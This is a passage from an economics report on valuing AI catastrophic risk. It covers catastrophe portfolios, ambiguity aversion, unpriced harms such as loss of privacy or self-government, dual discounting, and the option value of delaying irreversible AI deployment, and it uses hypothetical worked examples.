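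Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to rough estimates for seven threats: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Averting each was worth the cost when considered alone. With η at 2, the best policy was to avert all but climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it was to avert all but bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes, so it now included climate change, whose damage would be rare but severe.

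AI was not one of the seven catastrophes, but the same rule can be applied to it. In the hypothetical example below, the pandemic figures are close to Martin and Pindyck's for a mega-virus, and the others are invented. The AI programme would cost as much as a long halt to advanced AI development.

| Threat | Willingness to pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 16% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 5% |
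| AI | 20% | 17% |

Averting the AI catastrophe alone scores 1.04, so it is better than doing nothing. Averting pandemics and nuclear war scores 1.21, and adding AI lowers the score to 1.20. Once the government has paid for the other two programmes, the AI programme is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 16 percent of consumption. The benefits of a cheaper programme need to exceed its cost by a smaller dollar amount. An AI research budget of 1 percent of consumption would be worthwhile if its benefits, considered alone, were worth at least 1.3 percent.

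The result is sensitive to η. The expensive AI programme passes at any cost up to about 19 percent if η is 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom propose for Britain, and willingness to pay is unchanged. If η is 1, the interaction disappears, so the government can judge each programme separately.

Two further results favour many AI measures. People would pay more than half as much to halve a risk as to eliminate it. In the AI example, they would pay about 11 percent of consumption to halve the risk. When one measure reduces two threats, the government pays for it only once. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for instance, would protect against both ordinary bioterrorism and attacks planned with AI.

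The simple scoring rule no longer holds when catastrophes kill people, so an analyst has to calculate total wellbeing for every combination of programmes. In their 2021 paper, Martin and Pindyck find that people would pay around 10 percent of consumption to avert pandemics like the 1918 flu. With η at 3, about 40 percent of that comes from the background risk of economic collapse. Even with the value of life cut by more than half, they find that averting pandemics would be worth at least half a trillion dollars a year to the United States, whereas the budget of its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

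Human extinction fits neither model, because both assume that some people survive. The threat of future poverty makes it more valuable to avert another economic disaster, but a second extinction risk makes it less valuable to avert the first, because it shortens the future that people could expect if the first were averted. Pandemic defences that prevent extinction could therefore strengthen the case for AI safety, even though they compete with it for money.

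### When the probability itself is unknown

All these methods need a probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates for AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI at a cost of $6,000 per person. One group of experts puts the risk at 0.01 percent and another at 1 percent. Valuing a life at $10 million makes the programme worth $100 per person if the first group is right and $10,000 if the second is.

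| How the government weighs the experts | Value per person | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight to each group | $5,050 | Reject |
| Three-quarters weight to the higher estimate | $7,525 | Accept |
| Only the higher estimate | $10,000 | Accept |

The first row is ordinary expected value. Its main advantage is that the government treats dangers with the same average probability alike, wherever they arise. But the average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, and the equal weights are a guess. The result can look like a measurement even though the experts disagree about the probability.

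The second row is a simple form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds beyond the dislike of risk itself. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain why they prefer the first urn both when red wins and when black wins. The third row applies the extreme form of this caution, using a rule that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989.

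Supporters of a margin of safety think it is reasonable when the evidence is poor and the loss is permanent. One objection is that people who follow such rules may turn down free information, which is hard for a government to justify. Weitzman doubts that a special rule is needed, because in his model ordinary expected value already heavily penalises an unknown spread of outcomes.

Ambiguity aversion also does not always favour mitigation. If experts agreed on the size of the risk but thought the programme might remove anywhere from none to a fifth of it, a government that assumed the worst would treat the programme as useless and refuse to fund it. The effectiveness of AI safety spending is unknown too, so it is unclear whether ambiguity aversion should raise or lower an AI safety budget.

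Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome, regardless of probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends it in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) for cases in which regulators cannot assign probabilities, the worst outcome is terrible and avoiding it does not cost too much. In the best-known objection, the economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that maximin would require a New Yorker with a dull job to refuse a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash.

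For AI, maximin often gives no useful answer. The programme above removes only a tenth of the risk, so extinction remains the worst outcome with or without it, and the rule gives no reason to fund it. A permanent halt to AI might rule out extinction by AI, but humanity could still die out in a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop.

Expected value has the opposite weakness, because a large enough prize can outweigh any odds against winning it. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and often connect it with Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness is worth any earthly sacrifice. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. A big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little Pascal trusts him.

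Whether AI safety spending deserves this criticism depends on whose lives the evaluation counts. The Australian Treasury lecture mentions an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for everyone who has ever lived, about 10^29 in total. By that estimate, lowering extinction risk by one part in 10^20 would save a billion lives in expectation. If the evaluation counts only living Americans, at $10 million each, the same reduction is worth a small fraction of a cent. The calculations by Jones and by Shulman and Thornley are of the second kind. They also use risks of around 1 percent and reductions of one in a thousand or one in several thousand, which are not unusual in safety regulation.

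To avoid fanaticism, it is better to ask what evidence supports a tiny probability than to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million, as some people would. A country that ignored 10,000 separate one-in-a-million dangers would face a total risk of about 1 percent. Engineers can estimate a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail by testing many copies of it, but nobody can test a claim that a research grant lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20. The grant might just as easily raise the risk by that amount.

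## Harms that have no market price

AI could do lasting damage without killing anyone or lowering incomes. A government could use it to watch every citizen and suppress all opposition while the economy grew faster than before. An analyst who counted only deaths and lost output would miss this harm.

### What a financial estimate leaves out

| Harm | What a financial estimate would include | What it would leave out |
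|---|---|---|
| Loss of collective self-government, as voters and officials defer to AI systems they can no longer overrule | Costly errors, and the expense of restoring human control | People's standing to decide for themselves, even if the systems decide well |
| Entrenched authoritarian power | Slower growth and investors moving their money abroad | Fear, imprisonment and the loss of any peaceful way to remove the rulers |
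| Eroded privacy or trust | Fraud losses and spending on identity checks | Conversations people avoid because someone may be listening |
| Lasting suffering | Medical bills and lost work | The suffering itself |
| The end of a culture | Lost tourism and sales of books and music | A way of life, and what outsiders could have learned from it |

Such an estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu et al., 2019) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent in the long run. If losing democracy reversed this gain, income would end up about 17 percent lower. But a dictatorship with advanced AI might run its economy better than past dictatorships did. If incomes rose, an analyst who looked only at income would count the takeover as a benefit.

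The loss of a culture can look like a saving, because people who share one language spend nothing on translation. Surveys of what people would pay to restore the culture would not reliably correct this error, because children who grow up without their grandparents' language will seldom offer much to bring it back. The measured loss therefore shrinks as the culture disappears.

Suffering is hard to price because willingness to pay depends on income, and a prisoner can pay nothing to end his suffering. The value of a statistical life does not help either when people suffer for decades without dying sooner.

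### Why the price is missing

Sometimes the only obstacle to valuing a harm is a lack of data. Nobody knows how many people would stop looking up medical or political questions if they thought an AI system was monitoring them, but researchers could find out. Until they do, evaluations may value this harm at zero.

*Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, reports that this happened with an American rule on the water that power plants use for cooling. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) priced only the fish that people would otherwise have caught and sold, which were less than 20 percent of those the plants killed. It cited the other fish when it proposed a fairly strict standard. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House, made the EPA adopt a weaker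 standard with higher calculated net benefits.

In other cases there is plenty of data but no agreed way to put a money value on what is at stake. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other. The price people put on privacy depended on which card they started with. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity.

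Careful thought may not produce an exact rate either. Suppose a city council compares an AI camera network that would prevent 500 burglaries a year with leaving residents unwatched, and judges neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, preventing one more burglary would make the cameras better, but most councillors would still be undecided at 501. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. John Broome, another philosopher, suggested instead that the boundary between better and worse is vague. On both views the council has a range of acceptable exchange rates, which can be enough to make a decision. It might clearly accept the cameras if they prevented 5,000 burglaries a year and reject them if they prevented 50.

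Finally, people think some things should never be traded. A mother who refuses to sell her child for a million dollars would also refuse two million. Most countries ban the sale of votes even when buyer and seller would both gain. If a company offered every citizen $50,000 a year to give its AI system permanent authority over the government, a better survey would not reveal the right price, because people would object to the sale itself.

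### The dispute over pricing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value different goods in different ways. They use commodities, respect persons and may revere nature. Prices suit goods that people merely use. Cost-benefit analysis, in her view, treats the public as consumers with private tastes, whereas citizens who deliberate together give reasons and can change one another's minds. She also doubted that wage studies show how people value their lives, because a worker who takes a dangerous job to support her family may be meeting an obligation rather than selling her safety.

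Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, made a more practical case against cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). Industry can usually document what a rule will cost, but many of the rule's benefits have no price and are left out of the total. Discounting then shrinks the benefits that lie in the future, and the total doesn't show who gains and who suffers. With Rachel Massey, they also applied cost-benefit analysis to past decisions that most people now think were right. They concluded that it would have come out against the early removal of lead from petrol and in favour of damming the Grand Canyon.

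The history of leaded petrol also provides some evidence in favour of cost-benefit analysis. In 1985, when much better data on the health effects were available, the EPA used a cost-benefit analysis to justify cutting the remaining lead content by about 90 percent. This suggests the problem in the 1970s was largely missing data. The Grand Canyon is a better example of something many people would refuse to trade at any price.

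Sunstein and other defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that a government sets a price even when it refuses to name one. A government that rejects a $1 billion rule expected to prevent 50 deaths has acted as if each life were worth less than $20 million. If it approves another rule that costs $100 million per life saved, it could have saved more people with the same money. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that shifting money between American life-saving measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Heinzerling objected that many of the most expensive measures in their data had never taken effect.

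The arithmetic behind implicit prices is sound, and the argument is useful when a government must choose between two programmes that protect the same thing. It proves less about values that people refuse to trade. A state that spends $1 million on a fair trial has not shown that it would convict an innocent person for $2 million. Its spending gives only a lower limit on what it will pay, and we cannot infer from that what it would accept. Sunstein himself has written that some values are incommensurable, so his claim is best read as one about the consequences of decisions.

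### Goods that grow more valuable

Analysts who put a price on privacy or health should not assume that the price stays the same over time. As people get richer, they can buy more of most things, so the things that money cannot easily buy become more valuable by comparison.

Suppose people today would pay $1 million to avoid a certain loss of privacy, and the amount rises by 2 percent a year. In 50 years it will be about $2.7 million. Discounted at 3.5 percent, that is worth about $480,000 today. An analyst who left the value at $1 million and discounted it at 1.5 percent would get almost the same answer, about $475,000. Ignoring the increase and discounting at 3.5 percent gives only $179,000. In general,

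effective discount rate on the good ≈ r − v

where r is the discount rate on money and v is the yearly growth in the good's value. Using a separate, lower rate for such a good is called dual discounting.

The value of the good rises faster when it becomes scarcer and when other consumption is a poor replacement for it. Freeman and Groom express this as

v = (g − q) / σ

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, q is the growth in the supply of the good, and σ measures how easily consumption can replace it. The table shows a loss that occurs in 50 years and that people would value at $1 billion if it happened today. Consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, the supply of the good is fixed, and the discount rate on money is 3 percent.

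| σ | Yearly rise in value | Effective discount rate | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0% | 3% | $228 million |
| 2 | 0.75% | 2.25% | $331 million |
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | $480 million |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0% | $1 billion |
| 0.25 | 6% | −3% | $4.2 billion |

Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson applied this reasoning to climate change in *An Even Sterner Review* (2008). They modified Nordhaus's climate model so that people valued environmental amenities as well as ordinary consumption, and consumption could only partly replace those amenities. As nature became scarcer its value rose, so the optimal emission cuts in the model were much deeper. The effect could be as large as adopting a low discount rate like Stern's, although they left pure time preference unchanged. In a later version of the model by Drupp and Hänsel, which Freeman and Groom also review, growing scarcity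 raises the estimated damage from a tonne of carbon by more than 50 percent. This has about the same effect on policy as cutting ρ by 0.6 percentage points.

British officials have long treated health in a similar way. Under the rules that Freeman and Groom reviewed, they discounted money at 3.5 percent and health at 1.5 percent. The health rate omits the two points that reflect growing wealth, because a year of good health matters just as much to a richer person. Transport officials reach a similar result by raising the value of an hour saved in line with income.

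Freeman and Groom would drop the separate health rate and instead raise the value of health by about 2 percent a year. Everyone would then use one discount rate, and reviewers could more easily see whether an analyst had counted the same scarcity twice. HM Treasury's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion* had already rejected a special rate for nature on similar grounds. With the new headline rate of 3 percent, a 2 percent annual rise would leave health with an effective rate of about 1 percent. A health benefit 30 years away would be worth about 16 percent more than under the old rules.

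Rising values matter most if AI makes the economy grow very fast. In Chow and colleagues' scenario of 30 percent annual growth, a $1 billion benefit ten years away is worth about $67 million today. But if the benefit is a good that AI cannot make more plentiful, and σ is 1, its value also grows by 30 percent a year, so it is worth about $926 million today. Rapid growth is therefore a poor reason to neglect harms to things that growth cannot replace.

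### Where substitution fails

Of the AI harms above, loss of privacy is probably the best candidate for this method. Privacy comes in degrees, people already pay for it, and AI may make it scarcer. Loss of care and teaching by humans might also qualify. The difficulty is estimating v. For nature, Freeman and Groom can use an analysis of 735 estimates from 396 studies, which implies that its value rises by 1 to 2 percent a year. There is no comparable body of evidence for privacy.

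Trust may need a different adjustment because businesses depend on it. Freeman and Groom describe how a shortage of natural inputs that firms cannot replace slows consumption growth, which lowers the discount rate for every project. If AI-generated fraud made strangers unwilling to deal with each other, the economy could slow for the same reason.

A culture can reach a point where no amount of money compensates for further loss. Suppose a minority language needs 800 child speakers to keep its schools open, and the value of each additional speaker is inversely proportional to the number above that minimum. A fall from 1,000 speakers to 900 doubles the value of each one. At 801, the value is 200 times what it was at 1,000, and below 800 the formula gives no meaningful answer. A survey taken when there were 1,000 speakers would give little warning of this. Models of nature with such a minimum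 behave the same way, and Freeman and Groom conclude that governments should protect the minimum directly instead of looking for a high enough price.

The method works worst for self-government, which has no natural unit. People who can no longer remove their rulers also cannot count on keeping any compensation those rulers promised. The method also works poorly for lasting suffering, because wealth that goes to other people does not help those who suffer.

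Even where the method works, a constant rate of increase eventually becomes implausible. A good that accounts for 5 percent of everything people value today would account for about half after 200 years if its value grew by 3 percent a year while consumption grew by 1.5 percent.

### Four ways to judge one rule

Officials still have to make decisions about harms they cannot price. A hypothetical example is a proposed rule for AI agents that take over government work such as policing, tax collection and counting votes. Before an agency could use the agents, independent auditors would have to check that nobody had given them hidden instructions and that officials could shut them down. The officials compare the audits with cheaper spot checks and with a ban on using AI for such work. All the figures are invented.

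| Option | Yearly cost | Priced yearly benefits | Chance within ten years that someone uses the agents to seize lasting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | 1% |
| Spot checks | $0.6 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Full audits | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.5% |
| Ban | $9 billion | $1.5 billion | 0.2% |

The priced benefits come from fewer outages and wrongful decisions. On those alone, having no rule is best.

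**Listing unquantified effects.** The simplest approach is to report that full audits have a net cost of $0.8 billion a year and to describe what they protect next to that figure. Ministers then use their judgement, but they can easily follow the number and ignore the description. A break-even calculation makes the description harder to ignore. Without discounting, the audits are worth more than spot checks if preserving self-government is worth at least $6,900 to each American. The ban is worth its extra cost over the audits only if that value is above about $66,000. People who could never agree on an exact value might still agree that it lies between those two figures, which would make the audits the best of the three options.

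In cost-effectiveness analysis, the government sets a target and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. If the risk must fall to 0.5 percent, the cheapest option is full audits, at a net cost of $0.8 billion a year. Only the ban meets a target of 0.4 percent, and its net cost is $7.5 billion a year. The government therefore makes the hardest judgement when it chooses the target.

Officials can also use a target to set a price for other decisions. British officials value carbon emissions at the cost of meeting the country's climate target, and Freeman and Groom recommend considering the same approach for biodiversity. In the example, going from spot checks to full audits costs about $230 million a year per tenth of a percentage point of risk removed. Officials could charge that amount to any other project that raised the risk by a tenth of a point. Freeman and Groom point out that such a price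 does not show that the target was right.

**Multi-criteria scoring.** Officials can instead score each option from 0 to 100 on each criterion and add up the weighted scores. Suppose net cost and risk are weighted equally, and the best option on each gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Full audits score highest with 76 points, followed by spot checks with 62, while the ban and no rule get 50 each. If risk carries 80 percent of the weight, the ban scores highest.

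The result can also depend on options that nobody wants. If officials drop the ban from the list and rescale the scores, spot checks win with 64 points and full audits fall to 50, although neither option has changed. Careful analysts avoid this by adjusting the weights whenever the range of options changes. To do so, they have to decide how much money a given cut in risk is worth, which is the exchange rate that scoring seemed to make unnecessary.

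**Hard limits on risk.** A government can declare some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Gan's model of an AI company can include a similar limit. If the limit in the example is 0.5 percent, only the audits and the ban meet it, and the audits are cheaper.

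This is the same choice as under a 0.5 percent target, but a limit is harder to bargain away. If a company offered to save the government $20 billion a year in return for skipping the audits, officials with a target might relax it, whereas a hard limit would oblige them to refuse. A limit therefore suits self-government better than the other methods, at least for people who agree with Anderson. Its weakness is that officials could not tell whether an option carries a risk of 0.4 or 0.6 percent. They might do better to limit something they can observe, such as by forbidding any agency to use an AI agent that its staff cannot shut down.

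Limits can also conflict with cost-benefit tests. Freeman and Groom suggest that a project should pass both an ordinary cost-benefit test and a separate test of sustainability. If only priced effects are counted, no option in the example passes both, because each measure costs more than its priced benefits and the option of having no rule breaks the limit. They also describe an alternative in which options that break the limit are excluded and the best of the rest is chosen, which in the example would be the audits.

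### Unpriced effects in official guidance

The audits return 60 cents in priced benefits for each dollar spent. This shortfall would not rule them out under Britain's February 2026 Green Book. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), a project whose priced benefits fall short of its costs can still be good value if it has large benefits that officials cannot price. Officials should examine such projects rigorously and should not use benefit-cost ratios to compare projects with different aims.

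American guidance also allows for unpriced effects, but its emphasis has shifted with each administration. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which is in force again, encourages agencies to express effects in money and lets them consider others qualitatively. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) notes that the 2023 version told agencies to place a summary table of important unpriced effects prominently in the analysis. The economist Kenkel had objected that the draft of the 2023 version departed from standard cost-benefit practice in its treatment of such effects.

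In October 2025, OIRA's *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* set out unpriced benefits, mainly greater private freedom, that agencies could claim when they repeal rules. OIRA still wants numbers where possible. It gives pesticide disposal as a case that requires numbers, and the use of the American flag on wine labels as one that calls for purely qualitative treatment.

Shapiro (2025) argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memo in effect lets OIRA ignore evidence that a repeal would be costly. That is somewhat too strong, given the instruction to quantify where possible. But the memo is lopsided, and critics in the Yale Journal on Regulation complain that it omits the benefits of regulation. An agency that wanted to repeal the audit rule could cite the freedom of AI companies as an unpriced benefit. The memo does not similarly advise the agency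 to consider the voters whom the rule protects, although the 2003 circular would allow this.

None of this guarantees that agencies will consider catastrophes. The draft of the 2023 circular mentioned catastrophic risk in a footnote, which encouraged analysts to ask whether a rule might impose costs on future generations. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) went much further in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, proposing a minimum period that every analysis must cover so that agencies could not leave out long-run effects. The circular told agencies to count "important" and "likely" effects, and Winter and colleagues wanted it to say that these include very low-probability catastrophes. They cited evidence that people underestimate rare disasters, especially distant ones.

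They also wanted full review for any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a rule with a small direct cost, such as one governing who may download a model's weights, might otherwise not get detailed analysis. But almost any AI rule might affect catastrophic risk, so agencies would need a threshold to avoid long studies of trivial measures.

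Their most radical suggestion is to consider a zero discount rate for irreversible harms. They argue that discounting assumes people can invest a resource and have more of it later, which is impossible once the resource is gone. The relative-price method supports a zero rate for a good whose value rises at the same rate as money is discounted. But a zero rate goes too far as a general rule for irreversible harm, because any permanent loss, even one of a dollar a year, would eventually add up to more than the cost of preventing it.

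## Irreversible choices and the value of learning first

Economists can account for irreversibility by counting the value of delaying an irreversible choice until people know more about its effects, without using a special discount rate. This value can justify postponing a project even when its expected benefits exceed its costs.

The idea comes from two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop a natural area if nobody yet knows what it would be worth undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A standard evaluation would use the average of the forests' possible future values, and favor building if the road's benefits were larger. This ignores that a government can still build the road next year if it waits,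 but cannot bring the forests back once it has destroyed them. Henry proved that evaluations based on averages lead to too many irreversible decisions, even for a government that does not mind risk.

### A two-period example

The same reasoning applies to an AI system that nobody can withdraw, such as a model with freely downloadable weights. Suppose that a safe system would yield benefits of $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the system is harmful, in which case it still yields $10 billion in the first period but costs $60 billion in the second. Waiting for one period reveals the truth. Without discounting, the choices compare as follows, in billions of dollars:

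| Choice | If safe | If harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then deploy only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A now-or-never evaluation compares only the first two rows and favors deployment. Waiting is $2 billion better than deploying now, because it gives up $10 billion of benefits in the first period but avoids an expected loss of $12 billion in the second.

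The second-period benefits of a safe system have no effect on this comparison, since society gets them either way. Even if they were $1,000 billion, waiting would still be better by $2 billion. In 1983, the economist Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle", meaning that only the possible bad outcomes matter when deciding whether to postpone an irreversible investment. It holds here only if waiting reveals the truth and leaves the later benefits available.

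Discounting favours deployment, because the benefits of deploying early come before the harm. If d is the present value of one dollar in the second period, deploying now is worth 10 − 4d and waiting is worth 8d. Waiting is better if

8d > 10 − 4d

which means that d must exceed 5/6. If each period lasts five years, the discount rate must be below about 3.7 percent a year. The two official American rates therefore give opposite answers:

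| Discount rate | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6.5 billion | $6.9 billion | Wait |
| 7% | $7.1 billion | $5.7 billion | Deploy |

If the truth came out after one year instead of five, with the same payoffs, waiting would be better at both rates.

### Quasi-option value and real options

Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open because one will know more before having to make it. For the AI system, it is

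QOV = E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

Here B is the payoff from deploying in the second period, either $10 billion or −$60 billion, and E is the expected value. The first term is the expected payoff for a government that learns B before choosing. It deploys only a safe system, so it expects $8 billion. The second term is the expected payoff for a government that waits but learns nothing. B averages −$4 billion, so this government never deploys and gets zero. The quasi-option value is therefore $8 billion. It can never be negative, because a government can ignore what it learns.

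Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for using this figure. A government should act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

The net present value (NPV) is the result of the now-or-never evaluation, which is $6 billion in the example. The simple option value (SOV) is what a government would gain from being able to deploy later even if it learned nothing. The SOV is zero in the example, so the government should wait.

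Financial economists developed a similar idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* starts from the observation that companies usually cannot recover the money they invest but can often delay investing. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the opportunity to invest to a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. An investor who uses the option early gives up the chance to see how the share price moves before deciding. Economists call such investment opportunities real options.

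Dixit and Pindyck measure how much an investor gains from being free to wait rather than having to choose now or never. In the example, the gain is $2 billion ($8 billion minus $6 billion). This is also the most a government should pay for tests that would reveal the truth during the wait.

Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two measures are equivalent. Traeger shows that they generally differ but lead to the same decision if an analyst uses each one correctly. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* defines quasi-option value as the gain from waiting over the best immediate choice. Here that gain is $2 billion. An analyst who confused the measures and put this figure into Traeger's rule would compare it with the $6 billion and wrongly recommend deployment.

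A positive quasi-option value does not always justify waiting. If a harmful system would cost $30 billion instead of $60 billion, deploying now would be worth $12 billion and waiting would still be worth only $8 billion. The quasi-option value would be $6 billion and the simple option value $2 billion, which together are less than the $12 billion value of deploying now.

There are few estimates of quasi-option value for real decisions, and they vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the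 improvement.

### When waiting teaches little

Waiting may not reveal whether the system is safe. Suppose it does so only with probability q. If the government learns nothing, deploying in the second period has an expected value of −$4 billion, so it should not deploy at all. Waiting is therefore worth 8q, and deploying now is still worth $6 billion:

| Chance of learning the truth (q) | Value of waiting | Better choice |
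|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 billion | Wait |
| 90% | $7.2 billion | Wait |
| 75% | $6 billion | Equal |
| 50% | $4 billion | Deploy |
| 0% | $0 | Deploy |

With five-year periods and a discount rate of 3 percent, waiting is better only if q is above about 95 percent. The case for delay is therefore much stronger if researchers use the time to find out whether the system is dangerous. A pause without any safety research could be worse than immediate deployment.

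Tests can also be wrong. Suppose a test always gives a result but misclassifies 10 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of harmful ones. The expected cost is then $1.2 billion from missed dangers and $0.8 billion from false alarms. Waiting for the test is worth exactly as much as deploying now, so even 90 percent accuracy does not justify a delay in this example.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for laboratory research on AI models, but some dangers may appear only when many people use a system.

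If the government can learn whether a system is safe only by using it, and not by waiting, the best choice may be a small trial. Suppose it deploys the system to a tenth of its users in the first period, which yields $1 billion. In the second period, the government deploys a safe system to everyone, for an expected $8 billion, while a harmful one costs $6 billion, or $1.2 billion in expectation. The total is $7.8 billion, compared with $6 billion from full deployment, even though the government cannot undo the trial. This result assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users. Releasing a model's weights to a few people might not be much safer than releasing them to everyone, since any of those people could pass them on.

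### Mitigation can be irreversible too

Irreversibility can also be a reason to postpone safety measures. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility, one that favors waiting and one that favors acting early. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. But if the company waits and the pollution turns out to be serious, some of the damage may be permanent.

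AI security spending involves the same trade-off. Suppose that protecting data centres against the theft of model weights would cost $10 billion, which nobody could recover. There is a 30 percent chance that thieves can steal the weights, in which case they would do $20 billion of damage in each of two periods unless the data centres are protected. By the second period everyone will know whether the threat is real.

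Without discounting, building the defences now has a net value of $2 billion, because they cost $10 billion and prevent an expected $12 billion of damage. Waiting and building only if the threat is real has a net value of $3 billion. Waiting avoids a 70 percent chance of wasting $10 billion, which is worth $7 billion, but gives up $6 billion of protection in the first period.

But defences built later cannot prevent damage from weights that have already been stolen. If thefts in the first period would cause a further $10 billion of such damage in the second, building now is worth $5 billion and waiting is still worth $3 billion. Irreversibility can therefore favour early or late mitigation, depending on how much of the spending would be wasted and how much of the damage would be permanent.

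In Pindyck's model, a government can adopt a costly and permanent policy to stop a pollutant from building up. He assumes that the harm from pollution may rise or fall unpredictably, and that the government should act only when the harm reaches a certain threshold. In his main case, uncertainty multiplies the usual threshold by

m / (m − 1)

where m is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty increases. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no expected trend in the harm and a yearly standard deviation of 20 percent, m is 2. The harm must then be twice as large as a standard cost-benefit test would require before the government should act.

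The threshold for acting is lower when the damage is permanent. In another version of the model, the amount of pollution is uncertain. With moderate uncertainty, the government should act when the stock of a pollutant reaches about 13 million tons if 2 percent of it breaks down each year, but at about 7 million tons if none does. Greater uncertainty raises both thresholds.

Uncertainty always favours delay in these models because adopting the policy commits society to all its future costs, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. Pindyck thinks many environmental policies, such as the Clean Air Act, do involve such commitments, but he accepts that complete irreversibility may be an extreme assumption. Some AI policies are easier to reverse than the harm from delaying them. A government can repeal a testing requirement, but a company can release a dangerous model's weights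 in a single day and never get them back.

A government may still find repeal difficult. Officials whose jobs depend on a rule have a reason to defend it, and companies that have already paid to comply may want new rivals to face the same costs. In the two-period example, deploying now is better than imposing a temporary ban if there is more than a 25 percent chance that the ban would stay in force after researchers show the system is safe. This is true even when waiting is certain to reveal whether the system is safe.

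Temporary measures can reduce this problem. Another climate paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it may leave more flexibility. An AI testing rule could similarly expire after three years unless legislators renewed it. But it might lapse while the danger remained, especially if legislators were busy with something else.

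### Epstein's condition

The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 how to tell whether the prospect of learning calls for more or less caution now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state his condition using a function J(x, b), which is the best expected result in the second period if a government chose x in the first period and holds beliefs b after learning. J_x is the change in that result when x increases slightly.

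- If J_x is concave in b, better information makes the best first-period x smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If J_x is convex in b, better information makes the best first-period x larger or leaves it unchanged.

Learning spreads out the beliefs a government might hold. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the AI system is harmful, and then learns whether it is. Its belief will move to either zero or 100 percent. This spread lowers the average of a concave function of that belief and raises the average of a convex one.

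To apply the condition to the AI system, let x be the share of users who get it in the first period, and let b be the government's later estimate of the chance that it is harmful. Deploying to everyone in the second period has an expected payoff of 10 − 70b. If that is positive, the government will deploy to everyone anyway, so having deployed earlier makes no difference. If it is negative, the government is stuck with the users it already has. This gives

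J_x = min(10 − 70b, 0)

which is concave. Without learning, b stays at 20 percent, and full early deployment has a later cost of $4 billion, less than its first-period benefit of $10 billion. With learning, there is an 80 percent chance that the later cost is zero and a 20 percent chance that it is $60 billion, so the expected cost is $12 billion. The prospect of learning therefore changes the best choice from full deployment to none.

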